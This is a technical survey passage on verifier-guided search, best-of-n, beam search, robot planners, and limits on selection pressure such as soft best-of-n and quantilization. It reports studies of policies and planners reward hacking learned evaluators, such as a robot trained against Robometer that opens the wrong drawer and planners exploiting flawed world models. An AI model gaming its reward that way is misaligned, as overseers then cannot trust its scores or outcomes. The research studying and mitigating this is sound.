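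The team trained the verifier to give a score after every token but used it only to rank complete solutions. A verifier trained to score only complete solutions overfitted sooner and performed worse in the end. Training on every token also produces an evaluator that can judge unfinished solutions.

### Pruning partial solutions

An *outcome value model* estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. Developers can train one by having a language model complete the same partial solution several times and counting how often it succeeds. A *process reward model* scores individual reasoning steps and is trained on either human judgements of those steps or similar automatic estimates. The two overlap in practice, because researchers often treat a process reward model's score as an estimate of how promising the partial solution is.

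With either evaluator, beam search works as follows:

1. The language model writes several versions of the first step.
2. The verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best few.
3. The language model writes several next steps for each partial solution that remains.
4. The verifier scores the extended solutions, and the search again keeps the best few.
5. The search repeats steps 3 and 4 until the solutions are complete, then returns the one with the highest score.

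In best-of-n, a low score for one correct solution does little harm if another correct solution scores well. In beam search, a single round of bad scores can remove every partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, and more accurate scores later can't bring them back. The remaining solutions also tend to share their early steps, so they are likely to share mistakes.

Pruning saves the computation that best-of-n uses to finish solutions that have already gone wrong. Suppose a language model has a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. A guided search generates 8 versions of each step and keeps one, and the verifier picks a version with a fatal mistake 3% of the time. Best-of-8 generates the same total number of steps.

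| Length of solution | One sample is right | Guided search is right | At least one of 8 samples is right | At least one of 64 samples is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 35% | 74% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 50 steps | 0.5% | 22% | 4% | 28% |

For long solutions, guided search does better than repeated sampling with 8 candidates, because complete correct solutions are rare. With 64 candidates, repeated sampling does better, assuming the verifier still makes a fatal choice 3% of the time when choosing among 64 versions of each step.

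The last two columns show *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. Coverage counts a problem as solved even if a verifier couldn't pick out the correct sample, so comparisons that use it overstate how well repeated sampling would work in a system that has to choose its answer with a learned verifier.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove a lower limit on the risk of pruning. They call a partial solution *viable* if it can still lead to the right answer. Suppose the search keeps only one of $N^\star$ viable and $N^-$ non-viable candidates, and each score includes independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then for any number $\lambda$,

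$$\Pr(\text{keeps a non-viable candidate}) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^\star}\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma + \lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^-}\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $\Gamma$ is the largest advantage that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before the noise. The first factor is the probability that no viable candidate gets an error above $\lambda$. The second is the probability that at least one non-viable candidate gets an error above $\Gamma + \lambda$, which is enough for it to win.

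With one viable candidate, seven non-viable ones and $\Gamma = 2\sigma$, the best choice of $\lambda$ gives a risk of at least 12%. If every step is like this, the search completes ten steps without a fatal mistake at most 27% of the time. Generating more candidates at each step makes it more likely that at least one is viable, but it also gives the verifier more non-viable ones to overrate. Keeping $w$ partial solutions instead of one helps, because a fatal mistake then requires $w$ non-viable candidates to outscore all the viable ones.

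The theorem doesn't show that guided search is worse than the alternatives. If only one candidate in eight is viable, an unguided sample completes all ten steps about once in a billion attempts. The abstract also says that bad partial solutions become more likely to get spuriously high scores as reasoning gets deeper, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem assumes that noise stays the same or shrinks as the solution progresses, and only the accumulated chance of at least one fatal choice necessarily grows with depth.

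### Guided search in experiments

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) compares beam search with best-of-n, using the same process reward model for both and budgets of 4 to 256 generated solutions. Averaged over all the questions, the two performed about equally well at large budgets. But on the easiest questions, where better search could add the least, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. This suggests that beam search was exploiting the reward model's errors.

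In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) compared a wider range of methods on 23 sets of maths problems. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model and the process reward model its developers had released for it.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search keeping 4 partial solutions | 71.9% |
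| Keeping the best of 6 versions of each step | 71.6% |
| Keeping the best of 20 versions of each step | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Always extending the highest-scoring partial solution | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 samples right (coverage) | 79.8% |

None of the tree searches beat best-of-8, although they generated considerably more text. For beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, the differences from best-of-8 were not statistically significant. Choosing a step from 20 versions worked no better than choosing from 6. The reward model also limits best-of-8, because for about 7% of problems the sample contained a correct solution but the reward model scored a wrong one higher.

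The team attributes these results to unreliable scores for unfinished solutions. The correlation between the score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlations are therefore lowest for the early steps, although the abstract describes reliability as falling with depth. Some of this difference would occur even with a perfect evaluator, because an early step often leaves the outcome open. The comparison of problem sets is stronger evidence. The correlation was higher on the two sets that the reward model had trained on than on the others, so unfamiliar problems do make its scores less reliable.

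Guided search did slightly better than best-of-n in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025). On GSM8K, best-of-n solved 81.9% of problems, beam search 82.8% and Monte Carlo tree search 83.8%. On MATH, a harder set, the figures were 35.2%, 37.8% and 37.4%. But beam search generated two to three times as much text as best-of-n, and Monte Carlo tree search 13 to 24 times as much.

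Much of that text was redundant because the searches explored equivalent steps, such as "3+4=7" and "4+3=7", separately. After the team merged these steps, a search that always extends the most promising partial solution solved 83.6% of GSM8K problems with about as much text as best-of-n. Guided search can therefore be slightly more accurate than best-of-n without generating much more text. GSM8K is a favourable case because its solutions are short and the verifier was trained on problems from the same collection.

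The team also found that the verifier gave widely varying scores to different correct solutions to the same problem, especially when the problem was hard. A search can then abandon a good solution halfway because another happens to score higher. Averaging several verifiers and training them on less noisy targets improved all four search methods on all three problem sets.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, compared two evaluators and kept the rest of the search the same. They ran beam search with three language models of about 7 billion parameters each on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One evaluator was the language model's own average log-probability per token, the length-corrected score used in machine translation. The other was a process reward model trained on maths. The table shows how much accuracy changed relative to a single sample when the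 search kept four partial solutions.

| Language model | Own probability | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.1 points | +3.4 points |
| Llama | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

Standard errors were as high as 3.7 points, so neither decline is conclusive, but the contrast between the evaluators is clear. In one biology question, the search based on the model's own probability dropped the correct path, which scored −3.0496, because a wrong one scored −3.0405. In biology, 44% of the choices were decided by a difference of less than 0.1.

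Dalal and colleagues also derive a maximum useful number of candidates,

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in true quality between one correct candidate and the wrong ones, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. At roughly this number, the best wrong candidate scores as high on average as the correct one. That comes to 3 candidates for $\Delta = \sigma$ and 91 for $\Delta = 3\sigma$, so a modest improvement in the verifier allows a much larger search.

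But under the paper's own assumptions, search never does worse than chance, so $\hat n$ doesn't mark the point at which search becomes harmful, contrary to the paper's suggestion. With one correct candidate among $n$, a random choice is right with probability $1/n$. If all scores are equally noisy, the highest-scoring candidate is correct more often than that for every $n$. If the declines in accuracy are real, they need another explanation, such as errors that systematically favour wrong solutions.

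*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) also found that more computation can lower accuracy when a search aggressively maximizes noisy verifier scores, and that sampling methods were more stable. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the scores, beam search lost more accuracy than their own sampling method, particularly on the science benchmark SciQA.

### Stronger verifiers

Better verifiers allow larger searches before the benefits stop. *AgentV-RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train verifiers to give correct verdicts, then tested them with best-of-n on 500 problems from MATH. The strongest reached 73.8% accuracy with 32 candidates, 76.2% with 64 and 79.0% with 128. With an ordinary language model as the judge, accuracy over the same range went from 53.0% to 50.4% and then 51.0%. A trained verifier built on an older language model stayed at around 60%, so the training alone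 didn't guarantee that more candidates would improve accuracy.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) scored an AI agent's candidate actions at each step before the agent carried one out. As the number of candidates per step rose from 1 to 9, success rose steadily on two agent benchmarks. On TauBench it went from 48.7% to 55.7%, a gain of 7 points, and on Terminal-Bench it started at 49.8% and reached 54.3%. This shows that a learned evaluator can guide a long task step by step without causing an early decline in success.

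Neither result shows that the decline has disappeared. Accuracy with the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021 was also still improving at 128 candidates. Nine candidates per step is a small search, although selecting at every step of a long task adds up to considerable selection pressure.

### Exact checkers

A proof checker applies fixed rules to each step of a formal proof, and a program verifier does the same for a proof that a program meets its specification. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) contrasts such certification with a learned reward model, which only predicts quality and whose errors can depend on the kind of candidate. If the checker has no bugs, a larger search can't find a wrong proof that passes. Coverage is then the right measure of success, because the checker will accept any correct proof in the sample. The guarantee covers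 only the formal statement, so somebody still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem.

A checker can confirm that each step of an unfinished proof is valid, but it usually can't determine whether those steps will lead to a complete proof. A system can use a learned evaluator to choose what to explore and the checker to decide whether to accept a proof. The evaluator's mistakes can still waste time or make the search miss a proof, but they can't make the system accept an invalid one. The exact rules of chess and Go play a similar role.

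In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that tree search works best when the system can reliably verify final answers or very accurately distinguish good candidates from bad ones. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), which studies how to divide computation among problems, finds gains mainly with unit tests, proof checkers and answer keys. On the 500 MATH problems, replacing these with a strong process reward model preserved about half of the gain, and using a weaker reward model preserved only a small part.

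An exact checker doesn't ensure that extra search is worthwhile, though. In *AlgoVeri* (2026), language models wrote classical algorithms in languages whose verifiers check each program against a formal specification. When a program failed, the model could use the verifier's error messages to repair it. Gemini 3 Flash kept improving with more rounds of repair in two of these languages, Dafny and Verus. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, repair was no better than using the same computation for new attempts, and often worse.

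## Robot planners that search against a learned reward

A robot planner usually has no exact rules or proof checker to correct its evaluator. It scores movements with a learned reward and may also predict their results with a learned model, so an error in either can change what the robot does. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, calls the question of how far a policy can be optimized against them "largely undeveloped". Two studies from November 2026 measured the effects of optimizing at runtime.

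### Planning by sampling

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) tries random variations on a plan and averages them, giving more weight to those that score well. In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017), Williams, Drews and colleagues used it to drive a one-fifth-scale car aggressively around a dirt track. Such a planner can simulate 1,200 possible 2.5-second drives 40 times a second on a graphics processor.

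Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, combined MPPI with a reward model learned from preference labels. At every time step, their planner works as follows:

1. A cloned policy, which is an amortized policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour, supplies a plan for the next 20 actions.
2. The planner makes 256 variants of this plan by adding random noise to the actions.
3. It simulates each variant and adds up the learned reward along the way, which gives variant $i$ a learned return $\hat J_i$.
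4. It gives each variant the weight
$$w_i = \frac{e^{\hat J_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\hat J_j/\lambda}}.$$
5. It averages the variants using these weights, executes the first action of the average, and plans again from the state it reaches.

The temperature $\lambda$ sets the selection pressure. If one variant's learned return is 1 higher than another's, its weight is 1.4 times as large at $\lambda = 3$ and about $10^{43}$ times as large at $\lambda = 0.01$. Bakshi and Bose call these two settings gentle and hard search. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the planner follows the highest-scoring variant, as best-of-n would. At very high $\lambda$ it weights all variants equally, so the reward model has no influence. The weights have the same exponential form as the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

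Best-of-n selects one chat answer, but this planner selects 150 or 200 times per episode, and each choice affects the state it plans from next. A series of small errors can therefore lead the robot into states the training data never covered.

### Harder search with a reward learned from preferences

Bakshi and Bose used five simulated tasks. Two involve running robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. In the other three, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. For the runners, crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs of clips, and their labels agreed with the true ranking for 73% of the HalfCheetah pairs and 64% of the Hopper pairs. For the arm, a noisy simulated annotator labelled up to 2,000 pairs and agreed with the true ranking 86–88% of the time. The two researchers also labelled some of the arm's clips themselves, without being told which was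 better. They could answer "can't tell", and when they chose a clip, they were right about 97% of the time.

The planner simulated its variants with the true physics, so prediction errors couldn't cause its failures. As a control, the researchers ran the same planner with the true reward instead of the learned one. They also ran the cloned policy by itself and the planner with equal weights. The table gives the average true return.

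| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Equal weights (no search) | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Learned reward, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned reward, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

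On HalfCheetah, harder search lowered the return from 480 to 262 with the learned reward but raised it from 884 to 980 with the true reward. The reward model therefore caused the fall. The evidence that hard search did worse than the cloned policy is weaker here, because the cloned policy's average return of 412 has a standard error of 114. Hard search did no worse than equal weights. It lost the benefit of gentle search, but the noise in the variants had already reduced the return by more than a third compared with the cloned policy.

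On Hopper, errors in the learned reward may not have caused the drop in return. Harder search lowered the return from 575 to 396 even with the true reward, a larger drop than with the learned one. The robot fell before the end of most of these episodes. The planner adds up reward over only 20 steps, so it can choose a movement that earns reward now and causes a fall later. Under hard search, the difference in return between the true and learned rewards (396 against 356) was within the margin of error.

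Search did the clearest damage in the arm tasks. The cloned policy opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs. Hard search opened it in 11 of 20 runs with 500 synthetic labels and in none of 20 with 300 human labels. Gentle search with the same human labels opened it every time, but search at every temperature of 0.1 or below failed in all 20 runs.

More labels helped on the drawer task but not on plate-slide. With 2,000 synthetic labels, harder search raised the drawer return from 899 to 948, which is better than the cloned policy, but still lowered the plate-slide return from 977 to 319. Human labels weren't always worse than synthetic ones. On plate-slide, hard search scored 1,066 with 300 human labels and 499 with synthetic labels for the same pairs. On the window task, search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392 for every number of labels.

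The cloned policy was trained without the reward model, so these results show how much search can harm a good starting policy, but not how a policy trained against the same reward model would have performed.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The reward model trained on human drawer labels predicted 97% of held-out comparisons correctly, the best result of any that Bakshi and Bose trained, but it was the worst to plan with. They traced the failure to the 55 of 300 pairs that the labeller couldn't tell apart. When they put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random, but it never opened the drawer when they dropped the 55 undecided pairs and kept the rest in true order. The undecided pairs were close in quality, and a planner that compares small variations on one plan needs to rank close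 alternatives correctly. Leaving out such pairs makes a reward model look more accurate while removing the information the planner needs most.

A short calculation shows what accuracy on held-out clips leaves out. Let $J$ be the true return of a variant, $\sigma_J$ its standard deviation across the 256 variants, and $\rho$ the correlation between true and learned returns. For very gentle search, weighting by learned return raises the average true return by about $\mathrm{Cov}(J, \hat J)/\lambda$, at a KL divergence of about $\mathrm{Var}(\hat J)/2\lambda^2$. Eliminating $\lambda$ gives

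$$\text{gain} \approx \sqrt{2}\;\rho\,\sigma_J\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The gain depends on how well the reward model ranks the planner's own variants, which can differ greatly from how well it ranks the labelled clips. With 500 synthetic drawer labels, held-out accuracy was 88%, but $\rho$ for the planner's variants was only 0.07. On Hopper, the learned reward correlated at only 0.08 with the true reward for single steps in the labelled data, but $\rho$ was 0.66. In 11 of 13 settings, the formula predicted the initial gain to within 6%.

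A correlation of 0.07 should produce a small gain, so it can't explain the large loss on the drawer. Bakshi and Bose measured $\rho$ in states that the cloned policy visits, but hard search takes the arm to other states. In every setting where search did damage, except HalfCheetah, the reward model ranked the variants less accurately in the states that hard search reached. In one recorded episode with synthetic labels, the arm moved to a part of the workspace that the training data didn't cover and stayed there. With human labels, it made a pulling motion about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

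To separate the causes, Bakshi and Bose split the difference between the planner's return $R$ and the cloned policy's return $R_0$ into four terms for each step $t$:

$$R - R_0 = \sum_t \left(\Delta_t - c_t + \alpha_t + h_t\right).$$

$\Delta_t$ is the true gain from favouring some variants over others, $c_t$ is the loss from adding noise to the cloned plan, $\alpha_t$ is the effect of executing an average, and $h_t$ covers consequences that the 20-step return misses. On the drawer task, $\Delta_t$ summed to 632 with the true reward, −151 with 500 synthetic labels and −373 with human labels. On plate-slide, $\Delta_t$ was positive even with the learned reward, and the loss came from $h_t$. On the window task, search helped because noise did little harm and selection gained more than the noise lost.

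The learned return of the episodes the robot carried out did not always rise as the true return fell. With synthetic drawer labels, it rose sharply under harder search, which is overoptimization in the usual sense. It fell on plate-slide and with human labels. Bakshi and Bose interpret the fall as an optimizer's curse that recurs at every step. The planner chooses a plan that looks good, executes one action and replans, so it never collects the predicted reward. They do not claim to have proven this mechanism.

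Within each task, the true return lay close to a curve of the form $ad - bd^2$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same form for best-of-n with language models. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the curve peaked at a divergence between 1 and 1.5 nats, far below the 5.5 nats reached when one of 256 variants has all the weight. On the drawer task with 500 labels and on plate-slide, the true return fell from the start as the divergence increased.

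The damage also occurs without MPPI and with another type of reward model. In a best-of-n test, the planner chose among noisy copies of the cloned policy's next action. With a verifier trained on 500 synthetic pairs, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 actions gave a return of 530 on the drawer task, while executing a single noisy action gave 755. With 2,000 pairs, selection beat a single noisy action at every $n$. A reward model that scored camera images had almost the same held-out accuracy as the original one, but hard search against it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

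All of these tasks were simulated, and the reward models were small networks. Most averages come from ten runs, and the only human labels for the arm came from the two researchers. The finding that harder search can ruin a good policy is therefore much better supported than any estimate of how often this will happen.

### Best-of-n with a vision-language-action model

*Vision-language-action models* take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-n with one such model, $\pi_{0.5}$, on 60 simulated cases where the robot had to handle objects while avoiding obstacles and human hands. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A verifier predicted the result of each sequence and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and progress.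 The robot then executed the highest-scoring sequence for five control steps.

The verifier was a physics simulator with deliberate errors, not a learned model. One version added random errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted object positions. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The team also had an accurate simulator, so they could measure the true score of every chosen action. But a learned verifier's errors may follow quite different patterns.

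Averaged over all 60 cases and all three types of verifier error, best-of-n helped slightly. The share of episodes in which the robot completed the task without a safety violation rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. With a perfect verifier it rose to 49.8%, and nearly all of that improvement came from the first five candidates. The gap between perfect and faulty verifiers was larger for safety. A perfect verifier reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 4.5%, but the faulty ones reduced it only to 9.1%.

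Random position errors made the selection almost useless. With 75 candidates, the chosen actions had an average predicted score of 0.190 but a true score of 0.020, and safe completion was 44.5%. This resembles the case of independent noise, in which search mostly wastes computation. The two errors in the arm's response lowered safe completion less, to 48.7% and 47.8%.

For some tasks, adding candidates made the outcome worse:

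| Tasks | Error in the verifier | Candidates | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human interaction, hardest level | Arm responds too strongly | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Obstacle avoidance, easiest level | Arm responds too strongly | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Handing over a soda can | Object positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana | Arm responds too weakly | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

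Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, so they show that reversals can happen but not how common they are. The soda and banana figures come from only ten episodes for each number of candidates, so the soda result is a fall from five successes to one. With more episodes, the reversal remained on the human-interaction tasks, where safe completion fell from 77% to 64%, but weakened on obstacle avoidance. The average predicted score also fell in both of these groups, so neither shows a proxy score rising while the true score falls. That did happen when the task was placing a frying pan, where going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196 while the true score fell from just above zero to just below it. The robot almost never completed this task with the faulty verifier, but it always did with a perfect one.

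On the 40 easier cases, the team also counted *missed unsafe choices*, in which the verifier predicted no violation but the chosen action caused one in the accurate simulator. As the number of candidates grew, these rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. A filter that rejects actions with predicted violations can't prevent these mistakes, because the verifier predicts no violation.

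For position errors, the team used a fixed set of situations and always chose the most promising candidate among those predicted to be safe. The number of choices that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Some of this increase may come from 268 decisions that the team excluded from the count for 5 candidates because none of the five was predicted to be safe. With 75 candidates, at least one always was.

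A learned verifier can be more reliable under search if it is trained on enough suitable data. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) compared two verifiers by how far their selected actions were from an expert's. V-GPS, an earlier system's value function, got worse beyond 8 candidates. The paper's own verifier, trained on 20 million synthetic comparisons, outperformed V-GPS at every sample size and scaled up to 64 candidates, the most tested. This test favoured the new verifier, because its training comparisons had rewarded closeness to the expert's action in the same dataset. But it also did better on unfamiliar tasks with a physical robot arm, with a success rate of 60% over 40 trials, compared with 35% for the policy without search and 30% with V-GPS.

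### Exploiting a learned model of the world

When a planner predicts outcomes with a learned dynamics model, search also favours actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) calls such planning "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". In simulations from *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021), a planner that had to catch a ball in a cup found movements that the learned model predicted would send the ball through the bottom of the cup, although the model predicted collisions between ball and cup correctly in ordinary trajectories. For a humanoid robot, the planner found actions that the model predicted would make the robot float in mid-air. Some changes to training reduced prediction error but made the planner's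 results worse, so average accuracy was a poor guide to planning performance, as it is with reward models.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how this develops during a search. Their planners used *latent world models*, which predict a compressed representation of future camera images, and looked for actions whose predicted outcome was closest to an image of the goal. Most tests used the cross-entropy method, which sampled 300 action sequences in each round, kept the best 30, and drew the next round's samples from a distribution fitted to those 30.

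In one task, a simulated agent had to move through a door in a wall. The researchers executed the current plan after every round of search, always from the same starting position. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. In all 61 cases where they could compare a successful earlier plan with a failed final one, the model gave the failed plan the better score.

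They traced most of the problem to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model therefore underestimated how far an action would move the agent, and the planner chose actions that were too large. Fine-tuning on corrected positions raised the final success rate from 39% to 82%. The original model's error on held-out data had looked normal, presumably because that data contained the same mistake.

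Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner, and counted the problems that a planner solved after an earlier round but failed with its final plan. In seven combinations the planner lost 14–68% of the problems it had solved, and in the other six at most 8%. This measure somewhat overstates the harm, because random changes to a plan will also make it solve some problems and fail others it had solved. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, for example, the planner lost 16% of the problems it had solved, but its overall success rate fell only from 68% after its best round to 64%.

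Frequent replanning also limits the effect of evaluator errors. On the wall task, the model's released evaluation procedure stops searching after 10 rounds, executes the plan and plans again. The agent succeeded 88% of the time when it planned twice this way.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when a planner can choose from a large enough set of policies. It also derives a planning horizon within which a planner can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation.

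### Training a robot policy against a learned reward

A robot can learn to exploit a learned reward during training, without searching at runtime. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train policies against Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of a robot at work. The robot was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate at which the robot opened the upper drawer instead by 10.9 points. When the team trained on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

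Robometer's scores separated successes from failures well overall, because most failures made little progress and scored low. But the scores barely distinguished successes from attempts that opened the wrong drawer. Both scored far above the policy's average attempt, so training made both more common. A developer who watched only the success rate would therefore have seen an improvement.

The team then tested the policies on a physical robot arm, running 120 trials with the starting policy and 120 with the policies trained on each reward. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 10.0% for the policies trained on the true task outcome and 24.2% for those trained against Robometer.

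## Ways to limit how hard the search selects

A developer who can't make the evaluator more accurate can still limit how strongly the search follows it. The simplest way is to generate fewer candidates. Under best-of-$n$, an output is at most $n$ times as likely as under the reference policy, because the search can pick it only if one of the $n$ draws produces it. If the reference policy writes a disastrous answer once in 100,000 attempts, best-of-10 returns it at most once in 10,000. But a small $n$ makes the sample less likely to contain an excellent answer. Other selection rules are meant to gain more from the evaluator at the same risk, and each relies on an assumption about the evaluator's errors.

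### Using true scores to find the turning point

HedgeTune, the algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the $n$ at which the true score peaks. The developer first collects a set of answers with both proxy scores and true scores, which might come from a stronger judge that is too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to ranks $u$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0,$$

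where $q(u)$ is again the average true score at rank $u$. The left-hand side is the derivative of best-of-n's expected true score with respect to $n$, so it reaches zero where extra candidates stop helping.

The developer needs the true scores only once, but new prompts must resemble the ones in the calibration set. The method also relies on a single peak and can miss rare errors. If one answer in a thousand is broken, a calibration set of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no broken answer.

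### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

*Soft best-of-n* draws $n$ candidates and then picks one at random, choosing candidate $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{r_j/\lambda}},$$

where $r_i$ is its proxy score. At a temperature $\lambda$ near zero this is ordinary best-of-n, and at a very high temperature it ignores the scores. The MPPI robot planner uses the same weights but averages the candidates instead of drawing one.

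At a fixed temperature $\lambda$, selection pressure stays bounded as candidates are added. The output distribution approaches $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\lambda}$, the policy with the highest expected score $r$ for its KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that for scores between 0 and 1, the remaining KL divergence from this policy is at most $\sinh^2(1/(2\lambda))/n$ with $n$ candidates. Reducing this bound to 0.1 nats takes 14 candidates at $\lambda = 0.5$ and about 55,000 at $\lambda = 0.1$.

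Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n in a simulation where the proxy score was exact except among the top 5% of answers, where better answers got lower scores. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n at its best temperature achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small proxy reward models on comparisons with 25% of the labels flipped. With a well-chosen temperature, soft best-of-n reached the peak true score and avoided the later drop in that score. When a proxy was misleading throughout, the best temperature setting made the selection ignore it.

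The same team's *Best-of-Poisson* has only one setting to tune, $\mu$, compared with two for soft best-of-n. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many candidates. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. Khalaf and colleagues consider the uniform assumption nearly harmless because any scores can be converted to ranks. This conversion changes the objective, though, so Best-of-Poisson is close to ideal for raising the average rank but not necessarily the average score.

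### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor's *quantilization* ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy score and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, describes the bound she proved. Drawing from the top fraction makes no output more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If every output $y$ has some hidden cost $C(y) \ge 0$ that the evaluator misses, then

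$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[C] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[C].$$

If a system draws from the top 10% of the reference policy's outputs, its expected hidden harm is at most 10 times the reference policy's. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. These limits hold even if the developer doesn't know which outputs are harmful.

Best-of-10 has the same cap as quantilization that draws at random from the top 10%, but quantilization gets the highest expected proxy score the cap allows. With normally distributed scores, it raises the expected score by 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 for best-of-10. It also takes more computation, for example drawing 1,000 candidates and picking one of the best 100 at random. Drawing 10,000 and picking one of the best 1,000 would leave the cap unchanged.

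*When to use quantilization* explains that the guarantee depends on what the hidden effects can be. Suppose the evaluator can miss harms of any size but no benefits, and the reference policy's average hidden harm is at most $k$. Quantilization then guarantees a true value of at least the expected proxy score minus $k/q$, and no other rule has a better guarantee. A smaller $q$ improves this guarantee only if it raises the expected proxy score by more than it raises $k/q$. If the harm from any single output is limited, choosing the highest-scoring output can have a better guarantee. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only imitating the reference policy has any guarantee, because the policy's average could be acceptable even when large benefits elsewhere are offsetting large harms in the top fraction.

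MIRI also notes that the method depends heavily on the reference policy and does poorly in repeated games. The cap weakens quickly when a system makes many selections in a row. Drawing from the top half at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence 1,024 ($2^{10}$) times as likely.

### Pessimism and coverage

A *pessimistic* rule discounts high scores that may be wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any selection rule can do if the developer knows only the reward model's mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on the reference policy's outputs. The answer depends on *coverage*, a measure of how readily the reference policy produces the outputs of some better policy $\pi^\star$:

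$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\star}\!\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

If $\pi^\star$ returns only the best tenth of the reference policy's outputs, in their original proportions, $C$ is 10. Huang and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a true score closer than $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ to the score of $\pi^\star$.

For best-of-n, they show that the shortfall is at most about

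$$\frac{R\,C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

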